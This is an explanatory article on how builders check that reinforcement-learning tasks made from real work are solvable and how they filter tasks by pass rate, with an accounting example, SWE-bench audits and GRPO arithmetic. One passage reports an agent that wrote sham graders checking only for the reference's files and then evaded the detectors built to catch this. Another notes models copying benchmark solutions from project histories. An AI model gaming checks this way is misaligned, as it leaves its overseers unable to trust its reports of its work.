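# Solvability checks and difficulty filtering of training tasks made from real work

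## How a piece of real work becomes a graded training task

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. AI developers use it to teach language models mathematics, programming and office work. Many of the tasks start as work that somebody has already finished, such as a repaired bug, a banker's valuation or a closed set of accounts.

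A task made from finished work can look sensible and still be broken, so builders test their tasks before training on them. A solvability check is any test of whether someone can complete the task and whether the grader will accept a correct result. A difficulty filter is a rule that keeps or drops a task based on its pass rate, the share of a given model's attempts that the grader accepts.

### Learning from scores

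A task consists of an instruction, a working environment with files and tools, and a grader. For code, the grader is usually a set of tests. For a report or a spreadsheet, it is more often a second model that scores the work against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The model in training, known as the policy, sees the instruction and the environment but not the grader. Each attempt, called a rollout, ends when the model submits its work or runs out of time. Training then uses the scores to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored well.

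In this kind of training, the policy learns only from the score and is given no correct answer, so the grader's mistakes affect what it learns. It learns to produce more wrong or incomplete work if the grader accepts such work (a false positive), and to avoid correct work if the grader rejects it (a false negative).

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common training method in which the policy attempts the same task several times. Training makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, the scores don't distinguish better approaches from worse ones, as Barber and Denain explain in a study that the research organisation Epoch AI published in early 2026. The policy therefore learns about a task only from mixed groups, meaning groups whose attempts did not all get the same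 reward. The method is still used at scale. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection trained its Beam model with a "GRPO-style" method and generated over 100 million attempts in four weeks. The median attempt took about 12 minutes, and roughly one in fifty took more than an hour.

### An accountant's month-end

Take an invented case. An accountant at a kitchenware wholesaler is closing the books for March. The bank statement shows $218,905 in the company's account, while the ledger, the company's own record, shows $212,480. The accountant has to explain the $6,425 between them, and after an afternoon's work has done so:

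| What the accountant found | Share of the gap |
|---|---|
| Cheques that suppliers have not cashed yet | +$4,300 |
| A receipt on the statement that nobody entered in the ledger | +$1,900 |
| A supplier payment of $1,250 that a clerk typed in as $1,520 | +$270 |
| A bank fee that nobody entered in the ledger | −$45 |

Correcting the ledger for the last three items gives a cash balance of $214,605. The manager reads and approves the workbook, and everyone moves on to April.

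A task builder obtains the files and writes the instruction: "reconcile the March bank account, explain every difference and propose the correcting entries". The source files are the statement, an export of the ledger and the list of cheques. The accountant's workbook is the reference solution, the known answer supplied with the task. The builder also writes a ten-point rubric: four points for the right balance, two for the uncashed cheques, two for the typing error, one for recording the $1,900 as a customer's advance payment, and one for posting the $45 fee to office expenses.

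Real tasks look much like this. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes 160 tasks, 61 of them reconciliations, set in ten fictional companies at month-end. The tasks are for testing models, not training them, but they have the same parts: a prompt, source files, an expert's answer and a rubric. In the paper's worked example, a law firm wants its record of costs paid on clients' behalf checked against the general ledger. The firm has booked $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as an expense when they should be recorded as an asset. One strong model, Muse Spark 1.1, confirmed that both records showed a balance of zero and caught a small labelling problem, but it missed the $23,500 error and met only 11 of the 24 criteria.

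A rubric gives partial credit, but the training reward can still be all or nothing. For Beam's office tasks, Reflection added up the scores on the criteria and gave a reward of 1 if the total reached a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose the builder of the March task sets the threshold at nine points out of ten.

The parts of a task also have to fit together. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), the Accio Team's account of training a model for office work, treats a task as a contract between the request, the starting files, the tools and the hidden grading rules. The files must contain the evidence the request requires, the tools must be able to reach it, and the request must justify every grading condition. The March task violates these requirements twice.

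### What the conversion leaves out

The bank statement didn't show who paid the $1,900. The accountant phoned the sales desk and learned that a customer had paid in advance for an April order, so the money was a liability and not yet a sale. The files contain no record of the call, so even a model that gets all the arithmetic right can meet that criterion only by guessing.

Builders of professional tasks mostly leave such cases out. Benchek and colleagues removed 24 tasks in which the right response was to refuse or to ask for clarification, and they concede that this drops a skill accountants use constantly. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) turned work from 44 occupations into the 1,320 tasks of OpenAI's *GDPval*, and excluded work that needs extensive tacit knowledge, as well as communication between people. A builder can instead keep the gap and grade how the model handles it. *OfficeTown*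 (2026) does this in a reconciliation task for a fictional company, which requires the agent to name the evidence somebody would still need before making an adjustment. The builder of the March task could likewise give the point for flagging the $1,900 as unidentified and saying whom to ask.

The $45 fee raises a different problem. The task is underspecified because its grading depends on a rule that neither the instruction nor the environment reveals. At this wholesaler, bank fees under $50 go to office expenses, which everyone in the finance team knows but nobody wrote down. A model that posts the fee to "bank charges", as most outsiders would, loses the point. The same problem occurs in software. *PRAXIS* (2026), a study of unwritten knowledge in codebases, describes a coding agent that confidently submitted well-formed work that failed every test, because nothing it could see indicated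 the convention it had missed. *LHAW* (2026) sorts missing information into goals, constraints, inputs and context. When details of the expected output were missing, agents produced work that was correct under some reading of the request, but not the one the user intended.

Some tasks remain underspecified even after careful review. Each *GDPval* task went through at least three human reviews, and five on average, but the experts who graded them still rated about 8% as underspecified.

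When the phone call and the fee convention are both missing, flawless work on the March task earns eight points and fails. Worse, a model that happens to guess "advance payment" earns nine and passes. Some attempts in the group then pass and others fail, so the task looks suitable for training, but it teaches the policy to state guesses as facts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* raises the same concern about broken science and mathematics questions, which a model sometimes answers correctly by assuming things the question never stated.

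Real work can also stay open after delivery. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes jobs that end when the worker hands over a result from jobs that others must still approve or that later events reopen. Month-end accounts are the second kind, so the date on which the builder copies the files matters. A ledger exported in May may contain the entry "correct March supplier payment, $270", which makes the task trivial because the model need only read the answer. Or suppose the accountant learned in May that one of the uncashed cheques, for $700, had been lost, cancelled it and revised the March workbook. The reference balance would then be $215,305, which no one could derive from files that stop on 31 March.

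A less obvious loss is the search for relevant files. The accountant worked from a shared drive holding years of material, whereas the task builder supplies three files. Hua and Lian (2026) measured the effect of this change in *WorkWorlds*, using a reconstruction of a real pharmaceutical company. Two experts picked files for eight tasks, with a median of nine files per selection, while some employees could see 775. Agents met 76.7% of the rubric criteria with the hand-picked files and 68.0% with everything the employee could see. Nearly all of the gap came from finding the evidence; agents that had read the right documents did about equally well either way. Swapping one expert's selection for the other's changed the score on the same task by 6.6 points on average. The study covered only eight tasks from one company, and one task showed the opposite effect, but the results suggest that a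 task's difficulty depends partly on who chose the files. The wording of the prompt also affects difficulty. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut their prompts to 42% of the original length, leaving out hints such as where to find particular data.

The rubric has to be written from scratch, because nobody scored the original work when it was done. *BankerToolBench* (2026) draws its tasks from jobs that investment bankers had done. The committees of bankers who wrote the criteria struggled to agree, so rubrics "varied haphazardly between similar tasks". The project eventually gave the committees model-written drafts and target weights for each category of criteria.

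### The usual order of checks

Builders tend to run the cheap checks first:

1. Does the task run? The environment has to build, the files have to open and the grader has to return a score.
2. Does the reference solution pass? The grader should also give zero to an empty run, in which the agent does nothing.
3. Is the task clearly specified? A person or a model compares what the grader demands with what the instruction and the files reveal.
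4. How often does a model solve it? The builder samples a number of attempts and computes the pass rate.

For Beam's command-line tasks, Reflection required the reference solution to score 1.0 and the empty run to score 0.0, each in five runs out of five. A judging model then applied more than 15 quality checks, and live models attempted the remaining tasks. Across all kinds of task, filtering cut the pool from several million to nearly one million. *CodeMidas* (2026) follows a similar sequence for coding tasks. Two runs from the starting code must fail and four runs with the reference solution in place must pass, all in fresh environments. The project then removes tasks that a screening model always or never solves. Repeating the runs catches graders that produce different results for the same work.

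The March task passes the first two checks. The accountant's workbook scores ten out of ten because the builder wrote the rubric from it. Only the third or fourth check can reveal the missing phone call.

A person can also do the third check by solving the task blind, though this takes more work. Benchek and colleagues gave 20 of their tasks to independent accountants who had only the prompt and the files. The accountants' answers agreed with the reference on 19 tasks. On the remaining task, the answer differed on 3 of 19 criteria, and the task went back for revision. That is a defect rate of 5%, though with 20 tasks the true rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 25%.

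The fourth check is the hardest to interpret. A task is never-solved if none of the sampled attempts is accepted, and that result depends on the model and the sample as well as the task. *Occamy-1.0* notes that an infeasible task can look just like a hard one when both produce low scores. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists several ways for a task to seem too easy or too hard "for the wrong reasons". An answer that leaks into the question makes a task look easy, while a blocked website or an overly tight memory limit makes it look hard.

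### What a bad task costs

Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at AI labs and at startups that build training environments. Several put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. One founder said $20,000 was possible but rare, and prices that high come up mainly for complex software work. The study compares these prices with an estimated computing cost of about $2,400 per task.

That second number is a rough estimate from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, an essay from Mechanize, a company that builds such tasks and benefits when buyers pay well for them. They assume that each attempt uses 500,000 tokens (word fragments) at $15 per million, which comes to $7.50. A training run of 64 attempts then costs $480, and five runs over the life of the task cost $2,400. But the 500,000 tokens were a projection one year ahead. At the 100,000 tokens that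 Erdil and colleagues called typical in August 2025, all five runs together cost $480. The $15 rate is also the retail price of just one model, Grok 4, which they use as a stand-in for what the computing capacity could earn elsewhere.

Even the lower figure is comparable to the price of many tasks, so a task that no attempt can pass wastes its purchase price and then a similar sum or more in computation. Model attempts come last among the checks because they are also expensive. At $7.50 each, 64 attempts to measure a pass rate cost as much as a training run on the task.

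Builders broadly follow this sequence but disagree about how much its results prove. Some consider a task solvable if its reference solution passes the grader and an empty run does not. Some would train only on tasks the model sometimes solves, because only those produce groups of attempts that mix passes and failures. Others would also keep valid tasks that no model has solved yet, since the policy may start to learn from them as it improves. Some would rather audit and repair tasks than sort them by pass rate, because pass rate alone doesn't distinguish a hard task from a broken one.

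## The view that a task is solvable if its reference solution passes

The argument for treating a passing reference solution as proof that a task is solvable is strong on its own terms. Suppose the task is to close the books for March. An accountant has already done this, a manager approved the workbook, and the workbook still exists. Anyone who doubts that the task is possible can run the grader on the workbook and see whether it earns the reward.

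A reference run doesn't depend on how capable today's models are. If 64 model attempts all fail, the task may be hard or it may be broken, but one accepted reference shows that at least one submission earns the reward. Running a test suite also requires no judgement, since two people who run the same tests on the same code should get the same result. The run is cheap too, because tests need no language model, whereas a single model attempt costs $7.50 under Erdil and colleagues' assumptions.

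How much work each check takes matters because the collections are so large. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) started from 29.5 million proposed code changes, too many for any team to read, and ended with 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages.

Some developers conclude that a task is solvable if its reference solution passes. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes tasks, made from research papers, that require an agent to improve a measured result. It states that a high reward for the reference solution "establishes that the task is indeed solvable". In *Envs-FORGE*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) admit a generated task to training only if its reference solution earns the full reward, and they call this step "part of the data definition".

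### Before and after the repair

The oldest and clearest version of the check is in coding. Most coding tasks come from pull requests, which are changes a programmer proposes to a shared codebase (a repository) for its maintainers to accept. A pull request often contains both a repair and new tests for it, so a builder can use the repair as the reference solution and the tests as the grader.

*SWE-bench* (2023), a benchmark of real programming problems, established this approach. It ran each task's new tests on the old code, then again after applying the original repair, and kept the task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. Such a fail-to-pass test is evidence that the problem existed and that the repair removed it. Pass-to-pass tests, which succeed both times, catch attempts that fix one thing and break another. An attempt has to pass both kinds.

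In the March task, the balance criterion works like a fail-to-pass test because the uncorrected ledger's $212,480 fails it and the accountant's $214,605 passes. A pass-to-pass test might check that February's closing balance hasn't changed.

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) automated the comparison "to confirm task solvability". At least one new test must fail on the old code, every test that failed must pass after the repair, and every test that passed must still pass. About 153,400 candidates yielded 21,336 tasks, or one in seven. Installation was a large obstacle because the pipeline found a working setup for at least one task in only 31% of repositories.

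*Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) runs the full test suite on the original code, on the code with the new tests added, and on the code with both the new tests and the repair. It also records tests that were skipped or never ran, since these neither passed nor failed. It discards a pull request if any test passes on the original code, is missing once the new tests are added, and fails after the repair.

The "before" run needs this sort of care because a test suite can fail without testing the software's behaviour. *SWE-Factory* (2025) describes a case in which the test file tried to import something the old code lacked, so the test program crashed before running any tests. After the repair, all 21 tests ran and passed. A checker that looks only at whether the program ended with an error counts this as fail-to-pass.

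The starting code also has to be the right version. The version a pull request records as its starting point isn't always the one the programmer changed, and *K2-Horizon* puts the mismatch at about 15% of pull requests. For Beam, Reflection also sent its coding tasks back through the submission and grading path it used in training. A repair that passes on the builder's machine can still fail in that path if the memory limit is lower or the system doesn't transfer the changed files correctly.

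### Terminal commands, tool calls and documents

In a terminal task, the agent works by typing commands, and the grader then inspects the resulting files, computed values and sometimes running times. The reference solution is a script of commands. A builder runs the script in a fresh environment and calls the grader, then does the same with a script that does nothing. The second run catches graders that give credit for an untouched environment, for instance because the file they look for was there from the start.

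Tool-use tasks give the agent a set of functions, such as one that finds an invoice and another that cancels it. The reference is a list of calls to these functions, which the builder replays. *K2-Horizon* describes three checks for one family of these tasks: the reference runs, the grader accepts the resulting database, and the grader rejects the initial database. Reflection did much the same for Beam wherever a reference was available, requiring a reward of 1 for the replay and 0 when the agent took no action.

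However, replaying recorded calls doesn't check whether the agent can get the information it needs. In 59% of Beam's tool-use tasks, the agent must get details from a simulated user. A recorded call already contains those details, so it can succeed even if the simulated user would never have disclosed them.

Documents are the hardest case because the grader is a model and can score the same file differently on two readings. If the grader misjudges each of the March rubric's five criteria 3% of the time, independently, even the accountant's perfect workbook will sometimes fail. The workbook needs nine points to pass, so it fails if the grader wrongly rejects any of the three large criteria or both of the one-point ones. Its probability of passing is then 0.97³ × (1 − 0.03²), or about 91%, which leaves a failure rate of about 9%.

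Reflection relied on model attempts to establish whether its office tasks were solvable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* also gives examples of unstable grading on short answers. If the reference answer was 3.5 m/s, grading models were inconsistent about accepting 3.51 m/s or the same speed in centimetres per second.

A reference run can miss that problem completely. Beam's grader for web-search questions first compared the submitted answer with the reference and gave full reward for an exact match. Only answers that didn't match could go to a grading model. The reference matches itself, so replaying it would never run the unreliable model.

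### What five runs can catch

Reflection's five-out-of-five rule for Beam's terminal tasks guards against graders that give different results for the same work. It is stricter than a single run, but five runs can still miss a grader that is only occasionally inconsistent.

Suppose the reference solution fails 10% of the time by chance, perhaps because a test depends on how quickly a server starts. Five independent runs would all pass 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so the rule would catch the fault only 41% of the time. Reflection required three validation runs for another group of tasks, in which the agent rebuilds a feature removed from a working program. Three runs would catch the fault 27% of the time. A builder would need 22 runs to catch it 90% of the time.

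The rule catches severe faults much more often. If the reference solution fails half the time, at least one of five runs will fail 97% of the time. But five passes out of five are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any true failure rate up to about 45%.

A grader that rejects correct solutions at random 10% of the time can do real damage in training. Suppose the policy has mastered a task and solves it in all eight attempts of a group. The grader will reject at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. GRPO then trains on a group with mixed results, which pushes the policy away from whatever it happened to do in the rejected attempts.

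These figures assume that each run passes or fails independently of the others, but many faults depend on where or when the task is run. A task may pass all week on one computer system and fail on another, or fail next year when a web service has closed. Repeating the run on the same system won't expose a fault that occurs only on other systems. *SWT-Bench* (2024) reports that for 311 of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks, or 14%, the reference repair either couldn't run without errors or didn't reliably pass its tests. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI uses only 484 of the 500 tasks in that later, human-screened version of the benchmark, because those are the ones it could validate on its own systems.

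### What a pass leaves open

A successful reference run proves only that one route to the reward exists, even with a perfectly consistent grader. Three other things must also be true for the task to be fair to a model, and the run doesn't test any of them.

Replaying the reference solution doesn't test whether the instruction is good enough, because the replay doesn't use the instruction. A builder could delete it, or swap in the instruction from a different task, and the reference would score the same. The March workbook passes because the accountant had already phoned the sales desk and knew where small bank fees go.

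Another question is whether the grader accepts other correct work. The original programmer usually wrote the tests while looking at the repair, so the tests match it in details that a correct solution doesn't need. The March rubric's criterion for the $45 fee has the same flaw on a smaller scale.

A grader also has to reject wrong work, and an empty run is the easiest wrong answer to reject. A grader that checked only whether the March workbook contained a sheet called "Reconciliation" would pass the accountant's file and fail an empty folder, but it would also reward a sheet of nonsense with that name.

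Models do sometimes write graders nearly this bad. *K2-Horizon* used an agent to build both the environment and the grader for coding tasks, and accepted a task if the grader failed the original code and passed the reference. In early runs the agent often took shortcuts, and some of its graders only checked whether the reference's files were present. Such a grader fails before the repair and passes after it without running any tests. The developers added automatic searches for known tricks, but the agent found ways around them. They then had a second model read each grader and the record of its run.

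For a set of science tasks, the same developers submitted a range of bad answers (empty, wrong, malformed, cut short, partly correct) and required each to score zero. They also encountered a fault that running the reference solution cannot reveal. If the reference and the grader both derive the answer from the same mistaken formula, the reference passes and every correct attempt fails. To address this, they kept the two derivations separate and checked the expected answer against the original problem by a third method.

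Generated tasks also weaken the original argument. In *Envs-FORGE*, a model rewrites the instruction, files, reference solution and tests together, and nobody has done the resulting job in the real world. A passing reference solution usefully shows that these pieces are consistent with each other, but it doesn't show that a competent person would recognise the result as a correct answer to the request.

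### Three years of SWE-bench

SWE-bench's history best shows how much these gaps matter, because people have repeatedly re-examined tasks whose reference solutions had already passed.

In 2023 the before-and-after test runs, together with simpler filters, cut 90,000 pull requests to 2,294 tasks. A year later OpenAI asked 93 software developers to examine 1,699 of those tasks, with three developers on each. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that the developers flagged 38.3% for underspecified problem statements and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks it had examined. That figure probably overestimates the share of broken tasks, since a serious complaint from one of the three developers was enough to remove a task, and OpenAI itself thought the process overzealous. But even a much lower figure would count against the view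 that the original check was sufficient.

One discarded task illustrates the developers' objection. A user had reported that a text-processing function in the scikit-learn library ignored its `copy` setting. The hidden test required the function to issue a warning with an exact message, including the versions in which the programmers had declared the setting obsolete and would remove it. The programmers had settled on that wording in a discussion the agent couldn't see. The reference solution passes because it contains the message.

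The 500 tasks that OpenAI kept became SWE-bench Verified, but some still had basic faults. *TDD-Bench Verified* (2024) excluded seven because their environments couldn't be recreated. It excluded another 44 because the original tests either didn't go from failing to passing or never ran the lines that the repair had changed.

OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently over 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. These tasks were chosen because o3 had trouble with them, so the rate doesn't apply to the other 362, but the roughly 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16% of a benchmark that experts had screened by hand. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained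 on some of the problems and their solutions.

One of its examples, from the code-checking tool pylint, resembles the import crash that *SWE-Factory* describes. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the original programmer created as part of the fix and which the problem statement never mentions. The import fails on the old code and works with the reference solution in place, so the task looks like a clear case of fail-to-pass. A model that fixes the problem without using that name gets an import error and no reward.

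Another task came from a pull request that fixed three separate problems in the mathematics library SymPy. The instruction described only one of them, but the tests covered all three. Models often made the requested fix correctly but still failed the tests.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI whose builders did more than run each reference solution once. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe how software engineers built each environment by hand. The team then ran the tests on the original solution several times and removed any problem where they didn't pass consistently. Human reviewers removed fail-to-pass tests that were irrelevant to the task description or too broad. Writers added a list of requirements to each task and, where relevant, the names of the functions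 the tests would call.

Without the added requirements and names, GPT-5's success rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions, though some of it may reflect the loss of helpful detail. The reference solution passes with or without the added text, so running it could not have distinguished the two versions of the benchmark, even though GPT-5's scores on them differ by a factor of three.

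In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the 731 tasks in the public part of the benchmark. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious based on the instructions, tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one, AI agents inspected the code, ran tests and studied failed attempts several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced engineers formed a view of each task from its problem statement, tests and reference solution before seeing the filter's analysis.

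The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's own summary is "~30%". It sorts the faults into four main kinds, and the reference solution gets past all of them:

| Fault | What it does to an attempt | Why the reference still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Correct work fails over a detail of how the programmer wrote it | The tests match the original's details |
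| Underspecified prompt | The attempt misses a requirement that nobody stated | The original programmer knew the requirement |
| Low-coverage tests | Incomplete work passes | Complete work passes as well |
| Misleading prompt | Work that follows the prompt fails | The replay makes no use of the prompt |

Some of the faults are tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the Open Library project whose instruction called for one space, but whose hidden test required two.

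The exact percentages are uncertain. Nobody gave the 445 unflagged tasks the same deep review, so the audit leaves out any faults the filter missed. The engineers also knew that the tasks they reviewed had been flagged as suspicious, which may have made them more likely to find faults. They disagreed with the agents about the kind of fault in roughly a quarter of cases, and blamed low-coverage tests for 9.4% of the benchmark, against the agents' 4.1%. OpenAI builds models that compete on this benchmark, though its audit led it to withdraw its own advice after five months, which was unflattering to the company.

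Models can pass some of the tasks counted as broken. By the time of the audit, the best models were passing 80.3% of the public tasks. If the 27.4% counted as broken had all been impossible, no model could have passed more than 72.6%, so models must have passed a fair number of them. By the agents' count, low-coverage tests explain only part of the excess. The rest presumably came from lucky guesses, familiarity with the project's conventions, or having seen the answer. The Decoder reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

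OpenAI attributes the strict tests to their origin in pull requests. A programmer who adds tests to a pull request wants to confirm one particular change, and colleagues who read it can also see the discussion. The tests weren't written to judge every possible solution. Running the reference solution more often can't fix that, and it didn't when Scale AI ran it repeatedly.

### The defenders' reply

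Builders who rely on reference runs mostly concede all this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the runs as "necessary but not sufficient", because a reference script doesn't always follow the paths an agent would take and can hide problems in the environment. For example, a script that writes out a finished spreadsheet passes even if the environment lacks the program an agent would need to open the source files.

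Badertdinov and colleagues did not rely on their test runs alone either. They trained a model on the developers' verdicts from SWE-bench Verified to predict whether each task had a clear description and fair tests. The model was right about the tests 67% of the time and about clarity 79% of the time. Always guessing the more common class would have scored 80% on clarity, because 329 of the 413 validation examples belonged to it. Automating the developers' review cheaply was still a long way off in 2025, at least with that model.

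The defence, then, is that the check is a good test of one narrow question, whether some submission can earn the reward, and that critics blame it for not testing anything else. This defence has some merit. None of OpenAI's audits shows a reference run giving a false result on that question. Without the check, a builder would also have no quick way to tell hard tasks from environments that don't start.

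A task can still be solvable when its reference fails, because the reference may be out of date. If the builder of the March task wrote the rubric from April's workbook and then replayed the version revised in May, with its balance of $215,305, the run would fail on a balance criterion that a careful model could meet. A valid attempt by a model can also establish that a task is possible, as it did for Beam's office work. A failed reference run almost certainly means that something needs fixing, but it may be only the reference.

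Pipelines vary in how much filtering they still need after the reference solution passes, but it usually involves more than a few tasks. *K2-Horizon* reports that roughly 64,000 generated coding environments passed validation. Its developers then ran a model on each accepted task and had another model check the record of the attempt for problems such as missing packages and tests that never ran. They rated 38,000 as high quality and trained on those.

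## The view that training should keep tasks a model sometimes solves

A task with a working grader and a clear instruction can still teach a model nothing, because a model trained with GRPO learns only from groups of attempts that include both successes and failures. Many builders therefore measure how often a model succeeds at each task and keep the tasks it solves only some of the time. The arithmetic behind this is simple and mostly undisputed, but builders disagree about where to set the limits on the success rate and whose attempts to count.

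### What GRPO computes

For each task the policy makes a group of G attempts, and the grader gives each one a reward r. GRPO converts each reward into an advantage, a number that determines how strongly training pushes the policy towards what it did in that attempt, or away from it if the number is negative. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula as:

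A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the policy attempts the March reconciliation eight times and passes twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation, which measures the spread of the rewards, is 0.43. Each pass gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58.

If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean. The top of the fraction is then zero for every attempt, so the policy learns nothing from them. The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a system for training coding agents, adds one millionth. At the $7.50 per attempt that Erdil and colleagues assumed, the eight attempts cost $60.

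A model learns more from some mixed groups than from others. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that in a large group the advantage of a success approaches √((1 − p)/p), where p is the pass rate. That advantage is 3 at a pass rate of 10%, 1 at 50% and a third at 90%. Each success gets more weight when successes are rare, but there are fewer of them. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that the total size of the advantages in a group is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards.

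A pass-or-fail reward is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its mean is p. Squaring 1 or 0 changes nothing, so the mean of the squared reward is also p. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the mean of the squared reward minus the square of the mean, which is p − p², or p(1 − p). It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5.

The peak is fairly flat. A group with one success in eight still gets about two-thirds of the total push of a group with four. Tasks with low pass rates are inefficient to train on mainly because most of their groups contain no success.

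### How often a group is mixed

If attempts are independent, all G of them pass with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a mixed group is what remains, 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. *MGE-PO* (2026), a paper on training models for mathematics, proves that this too has its only maximum at p = 0.5. For groups of eight it works out as follows:

| True pass rate | Chance of a mixed group | Average attempts needed per mixed group |
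|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 8 |
| 20% or 80% | 83% | 10 |
| 10% or 90% | 57% | 14 |
| 2% or 98% | 15% | 54 |

At $7.50 an attempt, a mixed group costs about $60 at a pass rate of 50% and about $400 at 2%. Using larger groups doesn't avoid this increase. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) shows that when successes are rare, a mixed group of any size takes at least 1/p attempts on average, where p is the pass rate. At 2%, that is at least 50 attempts.

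Some builders derive their pass-rate limits from this formula. *DRIFT* (2026) requires at least 80% of groups to be mixed and uses pass rates from 0.2 to 0.8, for which the formula gives a mixed share of at least 83.2%.

All this assumes that the reward is all or nothing. Suppose eight attempts at the March task earn between four and eight points out of ten. With a threshold of nine, they all get a reward of 0 and the policy learns nothing from them. If the points were the reward, the better attempts would get positive advantages even though none passed. But partial credit can make a one-point grading error count as much as a complete failure, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. If seven attempts score eight points and one scores seven, the lower-scoring attempt gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as a single failure alongside seven passes would get under an all-or-nothing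 reward.

### Dropping groups that teach nothing

The mildest filter removes only the groups whose attempts all passed or all failed. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system, calls this dynamic sampling. The system draws more tasks than it needs and discards such groups until the batch is full. Without the filter, batches contain fewer useful groups as the policy improves, because the policy solves more tasks on every attempt, and updates from fewer groups are noisier. The system reached the same performance faster when it used the filter.

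The discarded attempts still use compute, though. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling substantially increased compute use and held back further improvement after accuracy peaked at around step 75, so cleaner updates don't guarantee a better model. The paper suggests this happened because dynamic sampling may delete a task's correct answers and keep the bad ones, but that explanation is doubtful because DAPO keeps or drops whole groups of answers.

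*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that a fixed number of attempts per task more or less forces the removal of hard tasks, which limits training to a narrow band of medium difficulty. It gives harder tasks more attempts instead. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives an example in which the easier of two questions gets four attempts and the harder one gets twelve, rather than eight each.

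How much this helps depends on how hard the harder question is. If the pass rates are 50% and 10%, the switch raises the expected number of mixed groups only from 1.56 to 1.59. If they are 50% and 2%, the number falls from 1.14 to 1.09. The easier question loses half of its attempts, and the four extra attempts barely help the harder one, because a task with a 2% pass rate needs dozens of attempts to be likely to produce a mixed group.

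### Bae and colleagues' bound and their balanced filter

Bae and colleagues go further than DAPO and argue for keeping only tasks with intermediate pass rates. They compare the starting policy with the best policy that training could reach if it rewarded success but penalised moving away from the starting model, with penalty strength β. They measure the distance between the two policies by the KL divergence, which is zero when both behave identically, and state that on a task with pass rate p it is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²). This lower bound is proportional to the reward variance, p(1 − p), so it peaks at a pass rate of 50% and is zero at 0% and 100%. At 0%, the policy has no successful behaviour for training to reinforce.

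The bound does not always hold. Its derivation drops some terms, and what remains is a good approximation only when the penalty is strong. The paper also gives the exact distance, log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β. With β = 0.1 and a pass rate of 50%, this distance is 4.3, well below the supposed minimum of 12.5. At this β, the exact distance is greatest at a pass rate of about 10%, and with a weaker penalty it peaks at an even lower pass rate. Some training runs, including one discussed below, use no such penalty.

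Under the exact formula, the policy can often gain more from a hard task than from one it solves half the time. But it gets fewer chances to learn from the hard task, as the mixed-group table shows. The case for medium difficulty depends on that table and on experiments, not on the bound.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, and mathematics problems. At each step the current policy made 16 attempts at a problem, and the problem entered the batch only if its pass rate lay within set limits. Sampling continued until 16 problems had qualified. A balanced filter places both limits equally far from 50%. With limits of 0.25 and 0.75, which the paper uses as an illustration, a problem stays if between 4 and 12 of its 16 attempts succeed. The limits that Bae and colleagues actually tested gave these results:

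| Pass rates kept | Average score on five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| All (plain GRPO) | 26.3 |
| Above 0 and below 1 | 27.3 |
| Between 0.1 and 0.9 | 28.4 |
| Between 0.2 and 0.8 | 29.8 |
| Between 0.3 and 0.7 | 30.1 |
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | 29.9 |

The model scored 20.2 before this training, so the best filter increased the gain from 6.1 points to 9.9. In a larger 7-billion-parameter model, keeping only tasks with pass rates between 0.3 and 0.7 raised the average from 39.6 to 41.8, while removing only the uniform groups raised it to 39.9.

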